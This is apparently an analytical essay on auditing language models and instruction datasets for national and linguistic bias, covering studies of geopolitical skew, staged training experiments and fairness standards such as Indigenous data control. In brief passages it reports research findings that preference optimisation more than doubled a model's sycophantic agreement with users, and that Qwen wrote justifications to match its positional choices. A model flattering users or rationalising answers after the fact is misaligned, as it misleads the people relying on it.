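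Models seem prone to this error. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for every country bunched near the middle of almost every scale. A country whose real average is moderate will then appear well represented, even if the model has no information about it and few of its people hold moderate views. A useful check is to compare the model's score with the score of a program that gives the same moderate answer for every country.

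Comparing the whole spread of answers within groups such as young, old, religious and secular people avoids these mistakes. Matching that spread is the right goal for a model that has to simulate a survey, but an odd one for an assistant. If an assistant drew its opinion at random from the distribution of American answers, a user who asked twice whether to raise her children in a religion might hear first that God is all-important and then that God doesn't matter at all.

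## How to tell whether the dataset or the developer's country is the cause

Suppose an auditor finds that a Chinese assistant describes a Hong Kong politician less favourably than an American assistant does. The developers may have used different instruction data, but they may also have trained their base models on different text or used raters who preferred different answers. Each developer has its own safety rules about what the assistant should refuse or treat with care, and Chinese law may require some answers that American law doesn't. If the auditor asked one assistant in Chinese and the other in English, the language of the prompt could also explain some of the difference.

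The developer's country can affect an assistant only through causes like these. A company in Beijing may collect more Chinese text, hire Chinese raters and follow Chinese law, and each of these would be an effect of where it is. An auditor therefore has to ask how much of a skew came through the instruction data, and whether data from another country would have produced less of it. Each available comparison changes some of the causes and holds the others still:

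| Comparison | Cause it isolates | What remains mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| Finished assistants from two countries | None | Everything except prompt language, if that is the same |
| A base model and its own tuned version | Post-training as a whole | Instruction data, ratings, safety rules |
| Versions of one model saved after each stage | Supervised fine-tuning or preference optimisation | The data and the training method used at that stage |
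| One base model tuned on two datasets | Instruction data | Every difference between the datasets, including country |
| Two base models tuned on one dataset | Base model | Pre-training text, size and design |
| One model asked in two languages | Prompt language | Quality of translation, and what the model read in each language |
| One model trained with and without a rule or filter | The rule or filter | Whether the developer adopted it by choice or by law |

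### How one country's text and laws reach another country's model

Pre-training text (the text a base model learns from) can favour a government even if the developer did nothing to cause this. *State media control influences large language models* compared the Chinese part of CulturaX with news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. About 3.1 million of the CulturaX documents, or 1.64 per cent, shared long passages with that news. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent, depending on the keyword. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so blocking official websites would leave most of them in the dataset.

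The researchers then gave Llama 2, an American model, further pre-training on different sets of Chinese documents, followed by the same English post-training. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Unscripted news from state-controlled media and ordinary Chinese web text had the same effect, but more weakly. Neither the developer's country nor the instruction data can explain the difference, because both stayed the same. However, the articles were added in one block near the end of training, where they may affect answers more than they would if scattered through trillions of words. The experiment shows that such text can change a model's answers, but the size of the effect in commercial assistants could be quite different.

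State media may matter more in languages with little other text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media makes up as much as 17.8 per cent of web data in Uyghur. If an assistant praises Beijing in Uyghur, an auditor should consider that source before blaming the few Uyghur examples in an instruction dataset.

National law can influence both what people publish and what developers keep. Russia restricts public support for LGBT rights, so Russian-language web pages on the subject are more likely to give the state's position. The Latvian company Tilde filtered Russian propaganda out of the text for its base model. One reason *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) gives is that the Latvian media regulator restricted websites linked to Russian state media, in decisions the paper describes as binding across the European Union. An assistant built on this model might be less favourable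 to the Russian government than a Chinese assistant, even if both developers used the same instruction dataset.

### Seven models before and after post-training

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, argue that geopolitical bias comes from post-training. They compared seven small base models (7 to 9 billion parameters) with the chat versions the same developers made from them. Three pairs came from Western companies and four from Chinese ones.

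The test used 79 short accounts of a dispute between two countries. In one, a military aircraft from country A enters the airspace of country B, which shoots it down. The model had to choose which country acted more justifiably and, separately, which acted less justifiably. Bladon and Bent filled in the countries with 28 pairs, each in both orders, and ran the test in English, French and Chinese. A model that favours China should choose China for the first question and the other country for the second. The main results therefore use only the 31 accounts for which the models usually chose different countries for the two questions.

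The score is the logarithm of the odds that the model chooses China:

$$L = \ln\frac{P(\text{China})}{P(\text{other country})}$$

so the odds are $e^L$. In English, the base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15, which is odds of 0.86 to 1, or a 46 per cent chance of choosing China in a typical case. The chat version scored 2.91, which is odds of 18 to 1, or 95 per cent. The shift of 3.06 multiplied the odds by $e^{3.06}$, or about 21. The paper's abstract calls this an 18-fold shift, but 18 to 1 is where the chat model ended up.

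The table below shows the English results for all seven families. A model with no preference would choose China half the time. In the last column, the chat models wrote a sentence or two of reasoning before choosing.

| Model | Developer's country | Shift after post-training | Chat model's score | China chosen in written answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | France | −2.04 | −2.77 | 25 |
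| Llama 3 8B | United States | About −0.75 | −0.96 | 50 |
| Gemma 4 8B | United States | About −0.75 | −1.01 | 29 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | China | +3.06 | +2.91 | 52 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | China | +0.42 | +0.17 | 44 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | China | −0.25 | −0.72 | 49 |
| GLM 4 9B | China | +1.36 | −0.10 | 48 |

The three Western models moved away from China and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it, so six of the seven shifts followed the developer's region. Qwen's shift is very unlikely to be chance, and it appeared even with invented countries, about which the model can't have learned any facts. The chat version favoured "Zhaodong", a name that sounds Chinese, and disfavoured "Bretherland", which sounds English.

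### How far the six shifts support the headline

Six out of seven is weaker evidence than it sounds. If each shift were equally likely to go either way, the chance of a result at least this lopsided in one direction or the other would be

$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{7}{6} + \binom{7}{7}}{2^7} = \frac{16}{128} = 0.125$$

or one in eight. Bladon and Bent report this figure, and also a test that takes the size of each shift into account, which gives p = 0.032.

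Both results depend partly on GLM. Its base version was already strongly against China, at −1.47, and Bladon and Bent suspect that its developer had included some instruction data in its training. They leave GLM out of their claim that base models are nearly neutral, but count it among the six models whose shifts follow the developer's region. Without GLM, five of the remaining six shifts do so (p = 0.22), and the test that uses the sizes of the published shifts gives a p-value of about 0.07.

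The scoring also considers only China. A shift away from China counts as following the region of a French or American developer, even if the model does not favour the developer's country any more. Mistral's chat model disfavoured France in English (a score of −1.46) and favoured it only when the prompt was in French. The Western chat models preferred other countries to China least strongly when the other country was the United States, although two of these models come from American companies. A fairer test would score every model on its own developer's country. Mistral would still be hard to measure, because in English its chat version put only 9 per cent of its probability on either permitted answer.

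Qwen's written answers give another reason for caution. It chose China about 31 times in 60, because it tended to pick whichever country came second and then write a justification to match. Bladon and Bent still found a preference for China in the probabilities when Qwen chose, but it had fallen to 0.84, or odds of 2.3 to 1. Someone who read only the answers would have noticed the preference for the second country but probably not the one for China. For an audit of what users see, the result from the written answers matters more than the 95 per cent.

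It is also uncertain whether the base models were neutral. Qwen's base version put almost all its probability on the two permitted letters, but a model that picks letters regardless of the story would do the same, and its score would average close to zero across both orders of the countries. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that post-training may have made the test sensitive to an existing bias. Asking the base model an easy question in the same format, such as which country shot down the aircraft, would show whether it could do the task.

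Even if post-training is responsible, the paper's title overstates the finding. Post-training consists largely of data, and some of that data comes from other models. Bladon and Bent did not examine the datasets or the people who wrote them, and they say they can't tell which part of post-training caused the shifts or whether anyone intended them. The comparison narrows the cause to something the developer did after pre-training, and an instruction dataset is one of several possibilities.

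Prompt language was a surprisingly weak explanation here. Five of the seven chat models favoured China more in Chinese than in English, but their base versions also moved that way, and the difference between chat and base models was small enough to be chance (p = 0.66). Qwen's preference for China was weaker in Chinese (1.92) than in English (2.91). *State media control influences large language models* seems to conflict with these results, but it used a different task. Its nine human judges found commercial models' Chinese answers more favourable to China than their English ones in 75 per cent of comparisons. Those answers were about China's leaders and institutions, the subjects state media covers most, while Bladon and Bent's scenarios could have involved any two countries.

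### Which stage of post-training matters

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) was an early attempt to follow models through the stages of training. It compared the Llama 2 and Mistral base models with four chat models built on them and, where public, with the versions saved after supervised fine-tuning. On 245 survey questions, post-training increased the models' agreement with Americans relative to their agreement with people in Jordan, China and Nigeria. All the base models agreed more with Nigerians than with Americans, while all the chat models agreed more with Americans. The changes were modest, at roughly 2 to 6 percentage points, and agreement with Americans did not change significantly relative to agreement with Germans or Australians.

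Supervised fine-tuning appeared to matter more than preference optimisation. In a game where the model had to guess a secret word from a conversation, fine-tuning one version of Mistral raised its accuracy by 29 points for American speakers, 20 for Nigerian speakers and 15 for Indian speakers, while preference optimisation changed accuracy much less.

In the same work, Ryan and colleagues found a national preference that training did not pass on. They used the reward model that had trained the chat model Starling to score answers naming different countries, for questions such as which country has the best flag. The resulting ranking closely matched American opinion in a Gallup poll, with a correlation of 0.85 to 0.93 depending on the year. But Starling's own ranking stayed close to that of its base model, probably because questions about countries seldom came up during preference training,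 according to Ryan and colleagues. So an auditor who finds a national bias in the ratings still has to check whether the assistant shows it too.

Ryan and colleagues used models that other people had released, which differ in data, training method and developer. To isolate the effect of the data, Bhatia and colleagues tuned the same Llama and Qwen base models themselves, on either WildChat or Alpaca. The two datasets produced different stances, and the models leaned the same way as their data. Of the relevant examples, 72 per cent in WildChat were neutral and 67 per cent in Alpaca were supportive. This is the best evidence so far that the choice of instruction dataset can set an assistant's values.

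American institutions released both datasets, and models from OpenAI, an American company, wrote the responses in both, so the difference between the resulting assistants isn't evidence about national origin. If two datasets with so much in common can produce such different assistants, a difference between one American dataset and one Chinese dataset could easily have nothing to do with their countries.

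Bhatia and colleagues found that ordinary preference data barely changed these stances, but when they used deliberately contrasting pairs, the effect depended on the training algorithm. When the preferred responses supported immigration, direct preference optimisation raised a small Llama model's support by 53 percentage points, while PPO, the reinforcement learning method used for InstructGPT, did not change it. Two developers with identical data could therefore produce different assistants because they chose different algorithms.

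Other traits appear during preference optimisation. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, the rate at which a small Olmo 3 model sycophantically agreed with users more than doubled at this stage. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) traces a preference for harmless options to the same stage in the Instruct version of Olmo 3.1. But the preference never appeared in Olmo 3 Think, which was trained to reason at length, even though it went through the same sequence of stages. The preference pairs for Instruct compared chat responses, while those for Think compared strong and weak reasoning. The content of the data seems to matter more than the name of the stage, so an auditor can't assume that a finding about supervised fine-tuning in one developer's pipeline holds for another's.

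### How much comes from the base model

In several experiments, the base model mattered more than anything done to it later. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tracked social stereotypes across more than 780 saved versions of models. It compared the probabilities that models assigned to paired sentences, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". In a small Olmo 2 model, the preference for stereotypes formed within the first 7 per cent of pre-training and changed little afterwards, including in post-training.

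Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used a design that suits the question about countries well. They trained each combination of two base models, OLMo and T5, and two instruction datasets, Tulu 2 and Flan, three times. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality". Models with the same base clearly resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data. But neither grouping fitted very well. On a measure of fit with a maximum of 1, grouping by base model scored 0.10 and grouping by dataset scored 0.03. OLMo and T5 also have different designs, so the effect of the base model may not come from the pre-training text alone.

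Base models can affect the preference stage too, because developers usually build a reward model from a language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical preference data. When the reward models scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Llama versions tended to give higher scores to words like "freedom" and the Gemma versions to words like "love". It took about 100,000 preference pairs to remove most of the difference. Llama's developer, Meta, and Gemma's developer, Google, are both American, so a similar difference between an American and a Chinese model would not be enough to show that national culture was the cause.

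These results don't contradict Bhatia and colleagues as much as they seem to, because the two studies measured different things. Yahia and colleagues measured which sentence a model rated as more likely, while Bhatia and colleagues measured the position a model took when asked for an opinion. A model can keep an association from its pre-training and still learn to give neutral answers.

Results for political opinions fit this account. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) compared Olmo 3's stances on eight policy issues with the stances in its training documents. The base model already leaned in the same directions as the tuned versions, but less strongly. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.8 to 1 in the main pre-training data and by 6.3 to 1 in the supervised fine-tuning data. At every stage, the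 model's stances correlated with those in its data at 0.91 or higher. But because all the datasets leaned the same way, the correlation can't show which of them caused the model's stances.

Other skews may have different causes. On LocQA, American answers became more common after tuning in every model family, partly because the tuned models listed more countries. An auditor should therefore specify the skew before naming its cause, since a missing fact about Ethiopia, a lean towards neutral answers and a preference for China may each come from a different stage.

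### The missing experiment

No study so far has tuned the same base model on comparable datasets from several countries. Itzhak and colleagues' design shows how to start. The figures below are invented, for the share of an assistant's descriptions of Chinese leaders that are favourable:

| | American instruction data (%) | Chinese instruction data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| American base model | 30 | 45 |
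| Chinese base model | 40 | 70 |

The finished American and Chinese assistants score 30 and 70 per cent, but those two scores alone can't show how much of the 40-point gap comes from the data and how much from the base model. In the full table, switching to Chinese data adds 15 points with the American base model and 30 with the Chinese one, while switching to the Chinese base model adds 10 points with American data and 25 with Chinese data. Made separately, the two changes account for 25 points of the gap. The other 15 appear only when Chinese data is combined with a Chinese base model, so they can't be attributed to either one alone.

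This would still compare one American dataset with one Chinese dataset, and Bhatia and colleagues' results show why that is too few. Suppose that datasets from the same country typically produce assistants that differ with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. With $k$ datasets from each country, the standard error of the difference between two countries is about

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}}$$

If $\sigma$ is 10 points, the standard error is 14 points with one dataset per country and 6 points with five. Asking the assistants thousands more questions wouldn't reduce it, because the uncertainty comes from the small number of datasets.

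A decisive experiment would need around five organisations in each of several countries, such as the United States, China, France and Egypt. Each would have people write responses to the same few thousand requests, in the same languages, under its own guidelines. No organisation could use a language model to write the responses, or the same model might write several of the datasets. The researchers would then tune copies of one base model on each dataset with identical settings, and repeat the tuning with a second base model from another country. They should train each combination of dataset and base model at least three times, since chance alone can produce differences. Yahia and colleagues found a 19-point range in scores for stereotypes about physical appearance among ten models that differed only in the random numbers used in training.

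A developer's country may shape a dataset partly through the subjects and languages the developer thinks of including, and giving every developer the same requests removes that influence. A second set of datasets, for which each developer chooses its own requests, would restore it. Comparing the two sets of results would show how much of the country's influence comes from what developers ask about and how much from the answers they consider good.

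A study also needs to separate the influence of the country where the developer is based from that of the annotators' own country. To test this, some Egyptian annotators could write under an American organisation's guidelines, and some American annotators under an Egyptian organisation's. If the results vary more with the guidelines than with the annotators' country, an audit should concentrate on the guidelines.

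The researchers should save a version of each model after supervised fine-tuning and test it before the next stage of training. For preference optimisation, they could give half the models a shared set of ratings and the other half ratings from their own country. They could add safety rules last, as a separate step. Researchers can't assign national laws at random, but they can train a model with and without the filter or refusals that a law requires. This measures the law's effect on the assistant, but not on anything else the developer does.

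All the versions would then take the same tests in each language, with both written answers and forced choices. Each should receive a score for its own developer's country and for every other country in the experiment. Without the scores for other countries, a general bias against China could again look like a bias toward France.

Paying people to write the responses is the main expense, because tuning a small model is cheap. A pilot could be fairly small, since Bhatia and colleagues saw stances change early in fine-tuning. An auditor with access to a developer's data and base model can run an even simpler test by replacing the suspect examples with neutral ones of similar length and tuning the base model again. If the skew remains after several runs, the suspect examples were probably not needed to produce it. If it disappears, they were, and the auditor can then investigate whether the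 country they came from had anything to do with it.

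## How to judge whether coverage is fair

Whether a dataset is unfair depends on what its developer owed to whom. An audit might find that 90 per cent of the examples are in one language, that one company made them all, and that the resulting assistant serves some users badly, but these findings alone don't establish what the developer owed. Critics from computational linguistics mostly object that speakers of different languages get unequal service. Critics from science and technology studies, a field that examines how technology and society shape each other, object more often to who makes the decisions. A developer could make service equal for speakers of all languages without changing who makes the decisions.

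### English as the default

A researcher who tests a method only in English can present it as a method for language in general, while one who tests in Igbo has to present it as a method for Igbo. If general results bring more recognition, ambitious researchers have a reason to work in English, and the next datasets will be in English too. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, found that the number of languages a paper covered did not predict how often other papers cited it. Researchers who did the extra work of covering more languages were therefore neither penalized nor rewarded in citations.

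The best defence of starting with English is that a common language makes methods easier to compare, and that many results carry over to other languages. Ma and colleagues' Japanese assistants, for example, learned to follow instructions by training on responses generated by American models. This defence is a good one, but it doesn't excuse leaving the language unnamed or assuming that a result holds in Igbo before anyone has tested it.

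Held and colleagues criticise a related assumption, that languages are "substitutable". In two widely used collections of multilingual tests, eight of the 12 tasks use data translated from English. Translation relies on each language having a way to express the same request. Languages often do, but Tamil traditionally uses different words for the children of a mother's brother and those of a mother's sister, so someone who translates "Write a birthday message for my cousin" has to choose a relationship the English author never specified.

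In *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology* (2020), Bird thinks that people treat perhaps a tenth of the world's languages as interchangeable codes. The rest tend to be oral and closely tied to a place. In *Local Languages, Third Spaces, and other High-Resource Scenarios* (2022), Bird therefore rejects a single scale from low-resource to high-resource and distinguishes standardised, local and contact languages.

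Bird's own work also contains the best defence of translation. Many Indigenous people use one language for local knowledge and another, which Bird calls a vehicular language, for clinics, schools and jobs. They already use the vehicular language for most of what language technology does, so Bird recommends supporting vehicular languages and their local varieties. For example, someone who speaks a small language at home may mainly want an assistant that explains a hospital letter in good Swahili. Translated data can therefore meet many needs if someone adapts the examples that depend on place.

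### Unequal usefulness

Language technology works much worse in most languages than in a few. The case against this inequality rests on the moral claim that nobody should get worse service because of the language they grew up with.

To measure the inequality, Blasi and colleagues give each language $l$ a usefulness $u_l$, which is a system's performance in that language divided by the best performance possible. They then weight the languages by the number of speakers $n_l$:

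$$M_\tau = \sum_l \frac{n_l^{\tau}}{\sum_{k} n_{k}^{\tau}}\, u_l$$

If $\tau$ is 1, every speaker counts equally, and if it is 0, every language does. Values in between are compromises.

In an invented country, 90 million people speak the national language as their first language, 9 million a regional language and 1 million a local language. An assistant's usefulness is 0.9 in the national language, 0.5 in the regional one and 0.3 in the local one. The last three columns show how much the overall score would rise if the assistant became perfect in one language.

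| $\tau$ | Overall score | Gain from national language | Gain from regional language | Gain from local language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

The choice of $\tau$ changes both the score and which language deserves attention first. Blasi and colleagues found this with real data. Weighting languages by number of speakers put Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish at the top of the list, although technology already serves them fairly well. Weighting all languages equally favoured very small ones, such as Itelmen in Russia and Warlpiri in Australia. A compromise between the two favoured languages such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba, which have many speakers and poor support.

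Blasi and colleagues also found that the economic output of a language's users predicted the number of papers about it better than the number of users did. This supports the critics because it suggests that research follows wealth more than need. But the two predictors are closely related, and the team calls this part of its work preliminary.

Published research is a weak guide to how well products serve people. The study's question-answering tests covered only 17 languages, and a language with no published result effectively counted as zero, even if a company's product worked in it. The results also predate today's assistants, so an auditor should reuse the formula with new scores.

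Defenders of large shared models can also point out that a model trained on many languages can give speakers of a small language a service they could never have paid for alone. The developers of the Tajik assistant Soro, for instance, used a Google model to write their examples. Holding back such models until all languages get equal treatment would deny Tajik schools this benefit. That is a reason to build shared models, but it doesn't justify the gaps between languages, because a real benefit can still be unfairly distributed.

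### Coloniality in datasets and hardware

Held and colleagues try to explain why the gaps persist even when researchers mean well. They use actor-network theory, which studies people and objects together as parts of one network. An object counts as an "actor" if it changes what people do, as a speed bump does by slowing drivers. In language technology, an existing English dataset is an actor because it makes another English experiment easier to run than a first experiment in Wolof.

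Held and colleagues combine this with the idea of coloniality, meaning patterns of power that began under colonial rule and outlasted it. English and French, for example, remain the languages of courts and universities in many former colonies. Their argument has three premises. First, colonial history left some regions with less digital text, money and infrastructure. Second, researchers build datasets from existing text, and models from existing datasets. Third, each stage needs equipment that is scarcer in poorer regions. If all three are true, inequality should grow from one stage to the next without anyone intending it.

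To test this, they compared the regions that take part in each stage:

| Stage | Measure | South America (%) | Africa (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text | Internet users | 16.4 for both together | |
| Datasets | 2,447 LREC papers | 2.12 | 0.54 |
| Models | 4,940 papers with phrases such as "our model" in the abstract | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Deployment | 97 papers from industry tracks and workshops on practice | 0 | 0 |

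Europe supplied 60.3 per cent of the dataset papers, though LREC's European base inflates that share. Neither the dataset papers nor the deployment papers included any from the Middle East.

The gap between internet users and researchers is too large to dismiss. South America and Africa have 16.4 per cent of the users but about 0.6 per cent of the modelling papers, or roughly 30 papers out of 4,940. The zeros at the deployment stage add almost nothing to this. If the two continents' share stayed at 0.61 per cent, the chance that 97 papers would include none from either is

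$$(1 - 0.0061)^{97} \approx 0.55$$

so the zeros are not evidence of a further fall. Held and colleagues acknowledge that their papers represent deployment worst of all, and that practitioners in poorer countries may gain less from publishing. A bank in Lagos can put an assistant into service without writing a paper about it.

China is harder to fit into the argument. Foreign powers dominated parts of the country for a century, yet its share rises steeply from the dataset papers to the modelling papers. Money, population and government policy seem to explain that rise better than colonial history does. The second and third premises could still be right, because data and hardware can preserve an inequality whatever first caused it. An auditor can use those two premises without deciding what that cause was.

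Held and colleagues also show that covering a language is different from giving its speakers a say in the research. Research on the languages of the Soviet Union surged between 1960 and 1980, and research on Middle Eastern languages surged between 2000 and 2010, both times of conflict with the United States. The number of researchers from those regions did not rise in proportion. The growth would have looked like progress in a count of languages, though outsiders' interests probably drove much of it.

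### Dependence and exploitation

In *Decolonial AI*, Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) apply coloniality to AI more broadly. They describe centres of power, which they call metropoles, and peripheries that are subject to the centres' decisions. One of their examples is annotation work, which companies often send to former colonies where pay is low and labour protection is weak. They grant that the work also brings income and flexible hours. A dataset with perfectly balanced languages could therefore still be unfair to the people who wrote it, and an audit of the text alone would miss this.

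Mohamed and colleagues describe three views of what it means to "decolonise". The first is to replace Western knowledge as the centre, which for an instruction dataset might mean starting from Kenyan requests instead of adapting American ones. The second is to keep the existing data and add other traditions alongside it. The third is to ask who chose the data, whom it serves and whom it leaves out. Adding 5,000 Kenyan examples would satisfy the second view but possibly neither of the others, so a developer who claims to have decolonised a dataset should state which view it means.

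Birhane (2020) argues in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* that companies design software around Western problems and values, that importing it leaves local developers with only add-ons to build, and that African countries then depend on products they can't control. Birhane cites an estimate that Nigeria imports 90 per cent of the software it uses. The best example of the mismatch in problems is breast cancer screening. Mammograms have helped in rich countries, but a comparative study found them a poor fit for sub-Saharan Africa, where patients are younger, often arrive with advanced disease and have fewer treatments available. The study favoured self-examination and clinical examination. An American answer about screening could be accurate for Americans and fluently translated, but still be bad advice in Malawi.

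The reply is that imported tools can also help local developers, who would otherwise have to build everything themselves. Birhane accepts part of this. She rejects a business model rather than AI or Western technology as such, and praises a Kenyan team's system for detecting disease in cassava plants. Open models also weaken the argument about dependence, because a developer in Nairobi can download one and keep it even if the company changes its terms. But that developer still needs computing power and training examples, so an open licence removes only part of the dependence.

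### Whose knowledge counts

Some critics describe the harm as epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wrongs done to people as knowers. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) explains its two forms. Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice leads people to disbelieve someone, as officials in Flint, Michigan, disbelieved residents who complained about discoloured water that turned out to contain lead. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when a society lacks the concepts to understand someone's experience.

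The second form applies readily to instruction data. An assistant might be trained on examples that cover grief counselling but not the Islamic waiting period for widows, which lasts four months and ten days. If a widow mentions that she is staying at home, the assistant might treat this as a symptom of depression. The fault is in what the examples leave out, since none of them is false or hostile. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) makes the same point about whole languages, which may thrive in daily life but be nearly absent online.

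Testimonial injustice is harder to apply, because a model doesn't hold prejudices or refuse to believe anyone. *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025), a study of Bengali, counts it as testimonial injustice when models give lower scores to sentences that mention particular religions or nationalities. That seems insufficient, because a low score alone harms nobody. Kay and colleagues give a better account, in which the injustice happens when people trust a model's output over the person it contradicts. An auditor therefore has to show how people use the output as well as how the model scores sentences.

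Researchers asked GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, about airstrikes in different languages. For Turkish airstrikes on alleged Kurdish militants, it gave lower death tolls on average in Turkish than in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language. For Israeli airstrikes, it gave higher ones in Arabic than in Hebrew. The likely cause is that newspapers in different languages reported different numbers. Someone who asked in only one language would have had no sign that the answer differed in another.

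Filters can also remove a group's words before training. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four training-data filters and three guardrails (which block text while a model is in use) on web sentences that mention gender or regional origin. The systems flagged mentions of transgender people, women and Central Americans disproportionately often. The best defence of such filters is that much online text about these groups is abusive and removing it protects them. The auditor can check whether a filter removes more than abuse from an instruction dataset by reading a sample of the discarded examples and looking for harmless ones, such as Guatemalans describing their own town.

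### Why some communities refuse to share their language

Most of these critiques imply that a dataset should include more people, but Bird's argument can lead to the opposite conclusion. Bird argues that a language belongs in some sense to the community that speaks it, and that outsiders have often taken recordings and texts without sharing control or benefits. On this view, asking for more data "to save the language" repeats the pattern, even when the motive is kind. In Australia, governments suppressed Aboriginal languages and children were punished for speaking them, so a request from another official or university may not sound like an offer of help.

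Bird gives an example of how researchers cut speakers out. A speech scientist asked a linguist for recordings and translations in a little-studied language, but didn't want the linguist's dictionary or transcriptions, or any contact with speakers. The scientist wanted to show that software could work without any of these. Bird also finds little evidence that 25 years of documenting endangered languages has done much to save them, which undermines the usual justification for collecting the data.

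People who object to an outside company collecting their language may give it freely to an organisation they trust. The Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media had a large archive of recordings that was slow and expensive to transcribe by hand, according to The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak*. So it built its own speech recognition. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* reports that more than 2,500 people signed up in ten days to read over 200,000 phrases, which produced more than 300 hours of speech.

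The organisation's licence takes its name from *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, and restricts the data to uses that benefit Māori. According to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*, contributors keep ownership of what they provide, and the licence forbids using the tools for discrimination. The article also explains that one person's consent may not be enough for a company to use information about a family or tribe, because that information belongs to many people at once.

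Open release conflicts with this. When OpenAI published Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, members of Te Hiku's language project responded with *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). In a passage quoted by Willison (2023), they ask where the Indigenous data came from, who gave access to it, and who gave anyone the right to build on it and release the result. Researchers usually praise openness because it lets outsiders inspect and reuse a system, but it is a problem for a community that wants to control reuse, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

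The law gives such communities little help. Running Wolf, who works on speech recognition for Native American languages, told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that a tribe's authority covers only work within its borders and that companies have no legal duty to pay for the data. Many communities therefore refuse to work with a handful of large corporations, which is one of the few forms of control they have.

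It can also mean that a Māori speaker who uses a commercial assistant at work gets worse answers, because the company lacks good data. Community control can reduce this problem. *Future-proofing te reo with data science* (Cleary, 2024) reports that Te Hiku's software reached 92 per cent accuracy and did better than large technology companies' attempts. That success was in speech recognition, for a language with a large archive and an established broadcaster. A smaller community might not manage the same.

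A deeper objection is that communities disagree internally. Bird concedes that "No community speaks with a single voice" and that outsiders can side with one clan or gatekeeper without realising it. If elders refuse and younger speakers want an assistant in their language, the developer cannot follow both groups' wishes. It should at least record whom it asked, what they decided and who disagreed. An auditor who finds no examples in a language also needs to know whether its speakers refused, because the gap may then be a sign that the developer behaved well.

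### Why national control is not community control

National datasets, which governments often propose as a remedy for foreign influence, do not guarantee fair coverage, because a country's own institutions can exclude people as effectively as a foreign company can. Birhane describes a Kenyan plan for biometric identity cards that required documents some ethnic and religious minorities had long struggled to obtain. Mohamed and colleagues describe a New Zealand government project that used predictive algorithms in child welfare and initially targeted Māori families. A dataset made in Wellington could therefore count as local even if Māori had no control over it.

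Speakers of the same language can also be served differently in different countries. Blasi and colleagues report that question-answering systems were about 10 per cent less useful to speakers of coastal Swahili in Tanzania than to speakers in Kenya. A Kenyan dataset might improve Swahili coverage without closing that gap. On values, Ziems and colleagues warn that governments may write the dominant views into law and policy, a risk that also applies to the ministry textbooks used to build Soro.

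National datasets can still be a good idea. A ministry may have money, archives and legal knowledge that a volunteer group lacks, and voters can sometimes replace a government, which they can't do with a company in California. But the auditor should check which regions, minorities and political views a national dataset includes, just as for a foreign one.

### One dataset, four standards

The invented country shows how much the verdict depends on the standard. Suppose its assistant's dataset has 10,000 examples: 9,000 in the national language, 900 in the regional one and 100 in the local one. An association of teachers wrote the regional examples and can withdraw them. The developer made the local examples from a Bible translation on a website without asking any speakers. (Held and colleagues note that religious texts are a major source of data for languages with little else online.)

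Suppose also that usefulness must reach 0.7 to be adequate, and that the assistant reaches it only in the national language. Six million speakers of the regional language and 800,000 speakers of the local language also speak the national language well.

| Standard | Verdict | What would improve the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share per language | Very unfair: the shares are 90, 9 and 1 per cent | 8,100 more regional and 8,900 more local examples |
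| Share by speakers | Fair: the shares match the population exactly | Nothing |
| Adequate service for each user | Unfair to 3.2 million people who have no adequate language | Better answers in the regional and local languages |
| Community control | Unfair to speakers of the local language | Their permission, or deletion of the 100 examples |

The four standards lead to conflicting remedies as well as conflicting verdicts. Deleting the local examples would satisfy the last standard but move the dataset further from meeting the first. Combining all four into one score would hide these conflicts, so an audit should name the standard it uses and report results for the others separately.

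Giving every language the same number of examples makes sense for an archive that aims to preserve them all, but it is hard to defend for an assistant, because a language with a million speakers would need as many examples as one with 90 million. Allocating examples in proportion to speakers is easy to explain and check. But under this standard, coverage of a small language could count as fair indefinitely even if the assistant doesn't work in it, because its share might be only 100 examples, which may be too few for any language.

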